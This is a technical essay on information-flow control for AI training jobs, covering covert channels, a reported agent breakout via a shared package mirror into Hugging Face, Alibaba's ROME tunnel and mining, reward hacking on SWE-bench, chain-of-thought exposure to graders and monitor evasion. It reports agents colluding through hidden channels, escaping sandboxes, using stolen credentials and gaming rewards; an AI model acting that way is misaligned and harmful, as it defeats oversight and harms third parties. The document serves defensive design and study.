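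When a context grows too long, many agents replace its early part with a summary that the model writes. The summary looks like the model's own text in the transcript, but it needs the labels of everything it replaced. A related problem is that an agent's own log can differ from what the model received. Where possible, *Roller* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system for collecting rollouts, therefore captures the requests themselves and starts a new training segment whenever the earlier context changes.

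No research group seems to have published a system that stores flow labels with rollouts and enforces them during training, although companies may have built one privately. The closest is Roller, which records a digest of each input file and the exact software environment, then decides whether each rollout may enter the training set. In one test of 196 configurations, it found and excluded eight rollouts whose reasoning settings didn't match what the researchers had requested. It checks things like reasoning settings, token limits and the model name, but not who may read the material or whether its source is trusted. A team could add flow labels to the same records and use them when deciding which rollouts to admit.

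The trainer would then have to enforce the labels. Checking each of 100 million rollouts against a central policy service could be slow, but the team could sort rollouts by label into separate datasets and check each dataset once, as Meta does with its tables. Job B cannot declare in advance what its rollouts will contain, so it would have to declare which labels the trainer accepts and set the rest of the rollouts aside.

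If a package later turns out to contain malicious instructions, the team could also use the records to find every rollout that read it and the first checkpoint trained on one of those rollouts. Deleting the rollouts would not remove their influence from the weights, so the team would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without them.

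## Shared services and hidden channels between jobs

A record of what each rollout has read is complete only if rollouts cannot exchange data without it being recorded. Job B runs thousands of sandboxes at once. They are not allowed to contact each other, but they all use the same package mirror. If one sandbox can change anything in the mirror that another can detect, the two can communicate. If the mirror can reach the internet, the sandboxes may be able to reach the internet through it.

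### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. Access rules alone can't ensure this, because the program has to read the data to do its work. Under Lampson's standard, a confined program may stop working, but it must be unable to leak data, whatever its code does.

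The most obvious ways for a confined program to leak data to its owner are to write it to a file the owner can read or send it to another of the owner's programs. The confined program could also encode data in the customer's bill, since the owner gets a copy. A less obvious method works if the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program opens the file for reading to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. With two more files as clock signals, the confined program can send a long series of bits this way. It could also switch between heavy and light use of the disk while the owner's program measures how fast the machine runs.

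Lampson used "covert channel" only for methods like the last one, which rely on something never intended to carry information. Today the term usually covers both storage channels, in which one program changes something another can examine, and timing channels, in which one program changes how long something takes.

Total isolation would prevent every leak, but Lampson considered it impractical because a program could not even ask the operating system for a file. Under a more practical rule, transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted not to leak the data. The customer decides in advance what the program may put into channels such as the bill and the disk, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. A customer who finds that overhead too high can accept some leakage and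 limit its rate. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Two sandboxes and one package mirror

Job B's manifest gives each sandbox a single right over the mirror, "fetch", which is partly a right to write as well as a right to read. A mirror usually keeps a copy of whatever it downloads, so a fetch request can change what the mirror stores.

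Suppose sandbox 1 contains a password that sandbox 2 lacks. If sandboxes may upload and download files, sandbox 1 can upload the password and sandbox 2 can download it. If they may only request packages but can see which names others have requested, sandbox 1 can request a package whose name contains the password. A name of 200 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, can carry 200 × log₂ 64 = 1,200 bits. If the package mirror accepts only the names of 1,000 approved packages, a request carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

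Hiding the list of names leaves a timing channel. A stored package arrives faster than one the mirror has to download first, so sandbox 2 can request a package and tell from the delay whether sandbox 1 has already requested it. Requesting a package also stores it in the mirror, so each package can carry only one bit. But 100 rarely used packages could carry a 16-character password.

Denning's labels show what a safe mirror would look like. Give rollout 1 the category R₁ and rollout 2 the category R₂, and let L be the mirror's label. Information can pass from one to the other through the mirror only if

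{R₁} ⊆ L ⊆ {R₂}.

No label satisfies this, so a system that enforced the rule would always block the exchange. With the empty label, the mirror can serve both rollouts but can't accept changes from them. In practice, the team fills the mirror before the run, and the sandboxes can only read from it.

Network access can pass through a shared service in the same way. The access matrix gives the sandbox no right to use the internet, but it gives the sandbox a right to use the mirror and the mirror a right to use the internet. If the mirror will fetch any address on request, the sandbox can reach the internet through the mirror. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the sandbox has the authority but not the permission. Even if the sandbox's own connections are blocked, Lampson's transitivity rule requires the administrator either to confine the mirror or to trust it not to forward such requests.

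### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report traces most of the activity to an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given software weakness. An internal research model was mainly responsible, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

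The sandboxes had no direct internet access. They installed packages from JFrog's Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran internally for the same purpose as job B's mirror. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could download packages, and that most agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

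Two decisions about access undermined this isolation. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential, which let agents store files that others could read, although installing packages requires only download access. The network rules blocked the sandboxes' own connections but not the requests that Artifactory could make for them.

The first messages came from training runs in which agents needed something they could not reach. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. According to OpenAI, the agents built this message board using the shared credential, without exploiting any flaw.

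By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On June 26, they used the shared credential and another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. OpenAI had several warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were still unaware of the board's significance |
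| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Artifactory had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of an administrator-level compromise | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
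| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

The rebuild deleted the old messages but didn't prevent new ones. On July 8, agents began writing messages as the names of new directories in Artifactory, which they could create without logging in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, note that this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. As they understand it, Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating. The three, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700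 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because AI agents did most of the reading, and the researchers expect some errors remain.

Also on July 8, agents regained internet access through a different flaw in Artifactory. Two days later, one found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 production servers and take full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Some of Hugging Face's permissions helped them spread. An account on one compromised server could read a secret belonging to the company's cluster-access tool, which listed about 54 destinations. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one process to having administrative access across several clusters.

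The agents used other companies' services, including an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open without a login. On July 19, agents also took over a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. Credentials they obtained there let them read 956 secrets, some of which belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, another model became an administrator of Artifactory with the help of key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read, so the cache acted as a storage channel between the two runs.

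### Access that was given and software that was broken

For the message board, the agents used only operations that Artifactory allowed. This was a failure of specification, because no rule in force forbade what OpenAI didn't want. Getting administrator rights and reaching the internet through Artifactory required flaws in the software, so those were failures of enforcement: the software's limits existed but did not hold.

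On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection. The agent then got out through Artifactory, which had no equally strict rule on its own connections.

The use of other people's Hugging Face credentials fits neither description neatly. Nobody had granted the agents this access, but Hugging Face's login checks worked as designed, since they accept a valid credential from anyone. In May, agents had already used six such credentials through WebCache, a separate service that gave some of OpenAI's workloads controlled access to websites. Those agents created a repository on Hugging Face, so WebCache must have let them write to outside sites as well as read them.

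How the tasks were specified also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This may be partly because agents worked longer on hard tasks, since participation on the board also rose with the amount of reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. An agent given one of these programs can get a passing score only by breaking a rule.

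Job B's team can use reference solutions to catch such tasks, but a task that tests whether a weakness can be exploited at all often has no reference solution. The team can instead let the agent report that the task seems impossible, which OpenAI now plans to reward.

### Alibaba's ROME training run

A training job at Alibaba got outside its environment without using a message board. *Let It Flow*, a technical report published in December 2025 by a team affiliated with the company, describes training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

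The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that starts inside a network and lets someone outside send commands back through it. Filters on incoming traffic do not stop such a tunnel, because the first connection is outgoing. GPU capacity meant for training had also gone to cryptocurrency mining, though the task prompts contained no instructions to mine or to open a tunnel.

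In *sfv's shortform* on the forum LessWrong, sfv read the episode as a possible attempt by the model to copy itself out of Alibaba's systems. A commenter replied that the agent may instead have installed a malicious package, because a tunnel into Alibaba Cloud would be much more useful to an outside attacker than to an agent already running there. The team's logs show that the agent started the steps that led to the traffic, but installing a package would also be such a step. The uncertainty matters more for judging the model than for setting permissions, because a block on unapproved outgoing connections applies to both the agent's code and a package's code.

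The incident account in *Let It Flow* mentions no broken software. Elsewhere, the report describes ROCK, the team's sandbox manager, which limits each sandbox's network access and passes outgoing traffic through a proxy, but the report does not say whether these limits were active during the incident. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers tightened restrictions afterwards. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud added a finer control that can block outgoing requests from customers' agent sandboxes by domain and web path. Its *ACS 2026 release notes* (2026) do not connect this feature to ROME.

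### Which rules would have stopped each step

For each step, the table lists a rule that would have forbidden it and the component that would have had to enforce that rule. The brokers in the table, like the one in job B's manifest, forward only approved requests.

| Step | Did it need a software flaw? | Rule that forbids it | What must enforce the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving files as notes in Artifactory | No | A sandbox may download packages but store nothing | Artifactory's permissions or a broker |
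| Leaving notes as directory names | No | A sandbox may request only approved package names | A broker, because Artifactory's own permissions were too broad |
| Reaching any website through Artifactory | Yes | Artifactory may contact only listed package sites | A firewall outside Artifactory |
| Becoming administrator of Artifactory | Yes | Sandboxes may not use its account functions | A broker |
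| Logging in with strangers' credentials | No | Outgoing requests may carry only the job's own credentials | A proxy that can read the requests |
| Taking over the machine under a sandbox | Yes | The sandbox may not control its host, a rule already in force | The isolation software that failed |
| Reading 956 secrets after a takeover | Yes, for the takeover | A machine's credentials open only what its work requires | The secrets store |
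| Opening ROME's tunnel | None mentioned | No outgoing connection unless a rule permits it | A firewall outside the sandbox |
| Mining on ROME's GPUs | None mentioned | Commands in a rollout may not use GPUs | The program that assigns hardware |

Only flawless software could have prevented the takeover of the machine. For the other steps that relied on a flaw, a rule enforced by a separate component could have made the flaw unreachable or limited its effects. That component must still be trusted. A broker, for example, can have flaws too, but it can be much smaller than a package repository with user accounts, plug-ins and support for many package formats.

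These are mostly least-privilege rules, but information-flow control would have caught some of the same steps for different reasons. If every rollout had its own secrecy category, no other rollout could have read its notes. A check on outgoing requests would have stopped agents from sending private evaluation material to public websites. Integrity labels would have covered incoming messages. In OpenAI's account, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not include them, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Under Biba's rules, reading text from an unknown rollout would have lowered the agent's integrity level, so it could no longer have changed anything more trusted.

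All of this depends on labelling Artifactory correctly. If OpenAI had labelled it as trusted, as Kim and colleagues did with package collections, a flow-control system would have treated messages from other agents as trusted text. Flow control also does little against the mining, which misused computing power and may not have revealed any private data.

Lampson's problem of finding every kind of storage also applies here. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also left messages in a second area of Artifactory's cache and in the descriptive fields attached to stored files. Others requested web pages with invented names, which Artifactory recorded. Some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95 percent of the forbidden communication through Artifactory, but an administrator who closed only that board would have left the other channels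 open.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is persuasive for the steps that required flaws, since capable agents will keep finding new ones. It is less persuasive for the message board, which a better specification could have prevented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

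Closing the board would also have reduced the damage from flaws. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a certain flaw. The probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent, whether or not the agents can communicate. On average, 1.2 agents can use the flaw if they are isolated, but if they share a message board, one discovery is enough for all 1,200 to use it.

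Changing the model's behaviour also helps, but it does not replace these rules. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce, by more than a hundredfold, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it.

### What OpenAI changed

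On July 20, OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory, and it later removed the service from that environment. It required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, whether directly or through other systems. They can get web content only as stored copies from one service, and only where a workflow needs it. Other research workloads can get live content through that service if OpenAI approves each case.

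Two independent sets of network controls enforce these limits, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. OpenAI designed them so that a compromised service cannot loosen its own restrictions. Confining the supporting services as well as the sandboxes matches Lampson's transitivity rule. But workloads still share the service for stored web content, and they could use it as they used Artifactory unless OpenAI also prevents them from changing what it stores or seeing one another's requests.

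OpenAI also added monitoring, including automatic review of the models' written reasoning. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the June 27 alert had already led responders to the message board, and the evaluation continued. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

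### The cost of removing shared services

OpenAI used Artifactory to give agents the packages they needed without letting them contact public collections directly, and to make installation more reliable. Replacing such a service with open internet access makes the sandboxes less confined, while removing it without a replacement makes some tasks impossible. The message board started because of impossible tasks.

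In response to the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. At the end of August 2026, its largest planned run was still on hold, and only some research workloads were slowly resuming. The delay also covered work on monitoring and on the models' behaviour, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for replacing shared services.

For job B, the team could install every expected package in the sandbox before the rollout starts. If the packages take up 20 gigabytes and 10,000 sandboxes run at once, separate copies would require 200 terabytes. Keeping a single read-only copy on each machine would take far less storage, but sandboxes on the same machine could still signal to each other by varying the load on its disk. The team would have to decide whether such a slow and noisy channel is worth closing.

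Keeping a live mirror and hiding its timing would use more sandbox time. If a stored package arrives in 0.2 seconds and a new one in 5, the mirror would have to delay every answer to 5 seconds so that response times don't reveal which packages are stored. A rollout that installs 20 stored packages would then lose 96 seconds. Over 100 million rollouts, the number in Reflection's main run, this would add up to about 2.7 million hours of sandbox time. Filling the mirror in advance removes the timing difference without the delay, because every package it offers is already stored.

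The drawback is that a model can use only packages that someone chose beforehand. A small share of tasks would probably need repair or removal, judging by Yan and colleagues' test without outgoing traffic. The team could use the reference solutions and the log of refused requests to work out which packages to add before the next run.

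## What the trained model and its grader may read from each other

Job B needs a grader, though it can do without a shared package mirror. A flow policy for the training loop must let the model's patch reach the grader and the reward come back, and block everything else. The hidden tests and the reference solution must not reach the model, or the reward stops measuring whether the model can write the code. The model must not change the grader or anything the grader reads, apart from the patch. NIST notes that the evaluation group METR has seen models raise their scores by editing tests or scoring code.

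OpenAI and Anthropic also try to keep the model's written reasoning from affecting its reward. Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers search it for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising a model for its "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most misbehaviour and makes the model hide its intent.

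### The permitted flows in job B

The policy allows these flows and no others:

```
task, repository    ->  model and sandbox
hidden tests        ->  grader
model and sandbox   ->  grader              patch only
grader              ->  trainer             reward only (0 or 1)
model and sandbox   ->  trainer, monitor    transcript with reasoning
trainer             ->  model               new weights
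```

The monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads transcripts for signs of cheating and reports to people.

This policy needs only two of Denning's categories: T for the hidden tests and reference solution, and C for written reasoning. The grader has the label {T}, and the model, sandbox, trainer and monitor have the label {C}. These labels keep the tests from the model and the reasoning from the grader. But because neither label contains the other, they also block the patch from reaching the grader and the reward from reaching the trainer. Each needs a small trusted program to remove its label first.

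| Data | Label when created | Label after release | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests, reference solution | {T} | Not released | Nothing |
| Written reasoning, monitor's verdict | {C} | Not released | Nothing |
| Patch | {C}, because the model wrote it after reasoning | {} | The program that copies out the patch |
| Reward | {T}, because it depends on the tests | {} | The program that records the reward |

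The trainer must read the reasoning to train the model on it, so the trainer's label can't stop it from using the reasoning to compute a reward. The policy therefore gives the stored reward an empty label and lets only the grader's release program write it.

A reward of 0 or 1 reveals at most one bit about the tests. If the model attempts a task eight times in each of three passes, it learns at most 24 bits, about as much as three characters of text. It is harder to limit what the grader learns from the patch, since the patch can be long and its comments can repeat the model's reasoning.

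Biba's integrity rule would forbid a trusted grader from reading an untrusted patch, which is another reason to run the patch's code in a separate process. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the agent's code runs as a user that cannot write the reward file or read the expected outputs. The grader builds the program from source instead of using files the agent compiled, and ends the agent's processes before computing the reward. If the build fails or too few tests run, the reward is zero.

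### Answers within the model's reach

Like job B, the SWE-bench family of benchmarks uses real repositories and bugs that somebody has already fixed. The fix may still be in the repository's version history if whoever prepared the sandbox restored the old files without deleting the later changes. The fix is usually on the public web too.

Models at first made little use of public copies. When NIST reviewed solutions to 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found only two that relied on looking up newer code, both by OpenAI's o3. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports far more use by a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. An automated auditor examined 731 of its runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, without seeing which had passed, and found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful runs. The model found the fix on the web in 57 percent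 of all runs and in the version history in 9 percent. After Jain's company, Cursor, removed the history and restricted the network, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor's own model fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Opus 4.8 could probably have solved most of these tasks without copying. It retrieved the fix in about 400 successful runs, but closing both routes reduced the number of tasks it solved by only about 100. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. A frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that counted as solved, and it still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked GitHub.

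Answers have leaked into training too. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a reinforcement-learning run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent, which would have put the model first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and it found that the sandboxes still contained the version history with the fixes. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) traces the same fault to the official SWE-bench sandbox images and warns that models in training tend to earn rewards by looking at future changes. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that models also recovered answers from build folders and other leftover copies of the code.

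While investigating the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI discovered a case in which an agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. But nothing reliably prevented it from writing files into the environment that stored the library, and by doing so it gained access to the original. It then submitted an exact copy and received a reward. The library's secrecy was lost because an integrity control was missing, namely a reliable restriction on what the agent could write.

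### How reward reinforces a forbidden flow

In reinforcement learning, a leak can make later leaks more likely, whereas an ordinary leak only exposes data. Training reinforces any rollout that passes the tests, including one that used a forbidden information flow.

Suppose training keeps only the rollouts that pass and makes the model imitate them. A fraction p of rollouts use a leaked answer and always pass, while the others pass with probability s. In the next round, the fraction that use the leak is

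p′ = p / (p + (1 − p) · s).

If s is 0.4 and p starts at 1 percent, p reaches about 50 percent after five rounds and 94 percent after eight. Most real methods also raise p, but in smaller steps.

OpenAI found that cheating of this kind rose during the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident. In one of those runs, attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task also rose. Some of the increase may reflect growing ability as well as reinforcement.

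Closing one route to the solutions may not undo what the model has learned. After Poolside cleaned the version history, Adams and colleagues found agents looking for solutions on GitHub. After GitHub was blocked, the agents looked in web archives and package collections. This suggests that training can reinforce searching for answers in general, not just one way of finding them. A team that finds a leak should therefore consider returning to a checkpoint from before the model began to use it.

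If the grader reads the model's reasoning and marks down rollouts in which the model admits to cheating, training can teach the model to hide the evidence. The model can raise its score either by not cheating or by leaving any mention of cheating out of its reasoning.

### Anthropic's exposures

In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still refrained from training on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic had the same fault in place when it trained two other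 models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving it away, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected this ability, but a more capable model might have improved anyway.

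For many of these tasks, the exposure may have had no effect. A program that checks a spreadsheet's final values doesn't use the model's reasoning. But the exposed reward code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to judge the quality of responses. Such a model could easily give a lower score when the reasoning showed that the model being trained had taken a shortcut.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other exposures. Claude Opus 4's reasoning reached the oversight signal, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to prevent this. A separate error affected less than 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research speculates that many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them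 all. It estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of weeks.

Anthropic accepts that its standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models, but says the errors pose no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level. Redwood Research agrees that current models are not very dangerous, but worries that outsiders cannot trust a company's safety assessments if the company can't reliably follow its own training rules.

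Anthropic and Redwood Research differ more on how strongly ordinary training affects reasoning. Anthropic says it does not generally reward reasoning directly for looking a certain way. Redwood Research guesses that the effect is significant anyway, because Claude does not sharply separate its reasoning from its answers, so rewards for the answers also change the reasoning. It considers this a bigger cause than the accidental exposures.

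### OpenAI's exposure

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect training on reasoning, and a scan of past runs showed that some graders had seen the reasoning of models in training. By the time OpenAI published its findings, it had released some of the affected models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

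Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of rollouts. OpenAI found no measurable difference between the rewards from graders with access to the reasoning and those without it. A measure of how useful the reasoning is to a monitor also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on this measure.

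Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that substantial harm is unlikely, and says the evidence removed 80 percent of the concern it would otherwise have had. It still objects that the comparison of graders cannot detect small effects. Rewording a grader's prompt might change 3 percent of its verdicts, which would hide a 1 percent change caused by letting the grader see the model's reasoning.

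In Redwood Research's hypothetical case, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. Since 1.5 percent of all rollouts are affected, the grader penalizes 15 in every million. The model could learn to omit such remarks without changing the overall measure. OpenAI staff considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood Research puts the chance that the models learned to suppress such remarks at roughly 3 percent. It adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

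OpenAI's other experiments found little change in the kinds of reasoning they tested, though most used more affected samples than the released models had. Redwood Research accepts this result for those kinds of reasoning but argues that training may suppress rare admissions at a different speed. The total amount of training also matters, because even a tiny fraction of a very large run can involve more training than most published experiments.

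Blocking the direct flow does not fully protect the reasoning, because the reward still depends on the patch, which depends on the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that reasoning became less informative in two of three environments even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward made this worse in all three. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause.

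### What a label check would have caught

Google and Meta check data labels when someone configures a training job. The table shows what a similar check could have done about these breaches.

| Breach | Check at job start | Check during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reaches the reward code | Catches it if reasoning has its own labelled field and each grader declares what it reads | Change the reasoning in finished rollouts and compare the rewards |
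| The fix is in the version history | Misses it unless someone has found and labelled the later changes | Flag commands that read later versions |
| The fix is on the public web | Cannot catch it by label, but can require a network rule | Block and log forbidden requests |
| The agent reaches the reference library | Misses it if the declared flows are correct | Enforce isolation and compare submissions with the reference |
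| The agent changes the grader's environment | Catches a grader set to run in the agent's sandbox | Grade in a fresh container and inspect the patch |

The reasoning exposures are the easiest to catch because they required no outside attacker or software flaw. Declaring that the grader reads "the transcript" isn't enough to catch them, though, if the transcript includes the reasoning. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a finished rollout and checking whether the reward changes. This tests noninterference directly on one pair of inputs.

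It also suggests reading 100 random samples of what graders receive. If 8 percent of episodes are affected, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. If 0.01 percent are affected, the chance is only about 1 percent, and raising it to 95 percent would require about 30,000 samples. Finding rare errors therefore requires an automatic test.

Labels are harder to apply to public copies of an answer, because a file on GitHub is public and only its connection to the task makes it an answer. Dan and colleagues therefore limit the sandbox's network access to the model's own server while the agent works. With the network open, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. The restriction prevented both. The researchers reopen the network for grading because 32 tasks download files then. The patch's code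 also runs during grading, so a stricter design would fetch the files before applying the patch.

With the network closed, some agents forged packages they could not download. Their solutions passed in the agent's sandbox but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch in a fresh container, because the patch did not include the forged files. A patch that included a forgery would still pass, so Dan and colleagues inspect patches separately.

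Monitoring can catch breaches that nobody anticipated when writing the policy. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists warning signs such as searches for the exact title of a bug report. When Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on known reward hacks, the component flagged about 90 percent of them often enough to rate them as severe. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks up to 50 times while reading the monitor's explanations, and about 40 percent fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train against the monitor. If the monitor's verdict entered the reward, training would select for behaviour that the monitor misses.

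### When a grader needs more information

Adams and colleagues argue that once agents have many tools, a grader has to consider how they reached a result as well as whether it is correct. Poolside is developing judges that read transcripts to detect known kinds of cheating. In an early test, telling the agent not to copy existing solutions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

Job B's policy could allow such a judge by releasing the model's commands and their results but not its reasoning. The judge would then have less evidence of why the model opened a page. Some cases are unclear even with the full transcript. One agent working on a graphics task found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

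Jain notes that some evaluations are meant to measure how well an agent uses a codebase's history or the web. The policy should explicitly permit this access for those evaluations, so that developers know what the score measures. Jain prefers tasks from private repositories because agents can then keep their usual tools.

Letting a reward depend on reasoning can also be useful. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* tested a reward that increased when the reasoning revealed more about the model's output. The reward kept the monitor accurate in all three environments and prevented cheating. Such a reward could be a declared exception to job B's policy, with its own tests for hidden reasoning.

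Data filtering is another exception, and it is easier to overlook. Anthropic used programs that could read the reasoning to filter some fine-tuning data based on transcripts from earlier models. Discarding a transcript because of its reasoning has much the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, so a policy that applies only to the reward code would not cover this flow.

The team also has to decide what to do when the monitor detects cheating by job B's model. Cancelling that rollout's reward would make the reward depend on the model's reasoning. When Anthropic's monitors detect a reward hack, the company looks for the cause and repairs the environment. The reasoning still influences training, but only through people's decisions about whole tasks. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the cheating a company observes may leave the kinds it misses. Job B's team could reduce this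 risk by withdrawing a flawed task for every rollout, whether or not the model's reasoning mentioned the flaw.

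## What a model knows or passes on without being granted it

The manifests, labels and flow rules for jobs A and B are based on the assumption that correct permissions, if the system enforces them, limit what a job can learn and affect. This assumption depends on four premises.

1. A job gains access to a resource only through a grant.
2. Withholding data from a job also withholds the information in it.
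3. Data with a harmless label carries nothing restricted.
4. Removing a grant removes its effects.

An ordinary program comes close to meeting all four. Under the object-capability rule, it can use only references that it started with, created or received. A compression program doesn't infer the contents of a file it can't open, and once it loses access to a file, it keeps at most a copy. A trained model is different because its weights retain some information from its training data. One line of Job B's manifest lets the trainer read the starting weights, and nobody can list all the information those weights contain.

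### Keys memorised from training text

The first premise holds for capabilities that a kernel protects. Most cloud services instead accept a string as a credential, and that string can appear in training data. A model that has memorised a working key has access that no one granted to the job.

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, counted the working secrets in the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used as training text. A scanner searched the release's 2.67 billion pages for strings that resembled keys or passwords and checked whether the relevant service accepted them. It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages. Of these secrets, 63 percent appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Models are more likely to reproduce repeated text, as the tests of VaultGemma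 showed.

The total probably overstates the danger. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, point out that Leon's scan did not separate sensitive keys from those that companies publish on purpose. They studied about 10 million websites in September 2025 and tested keys for 14 services, including cloud and payment providers. Of some 2 million candidate keys, 1,748 were valid. Many of these were in scripts that a browser loads with the page, so a corpus built only from the pages' own text would miss them.

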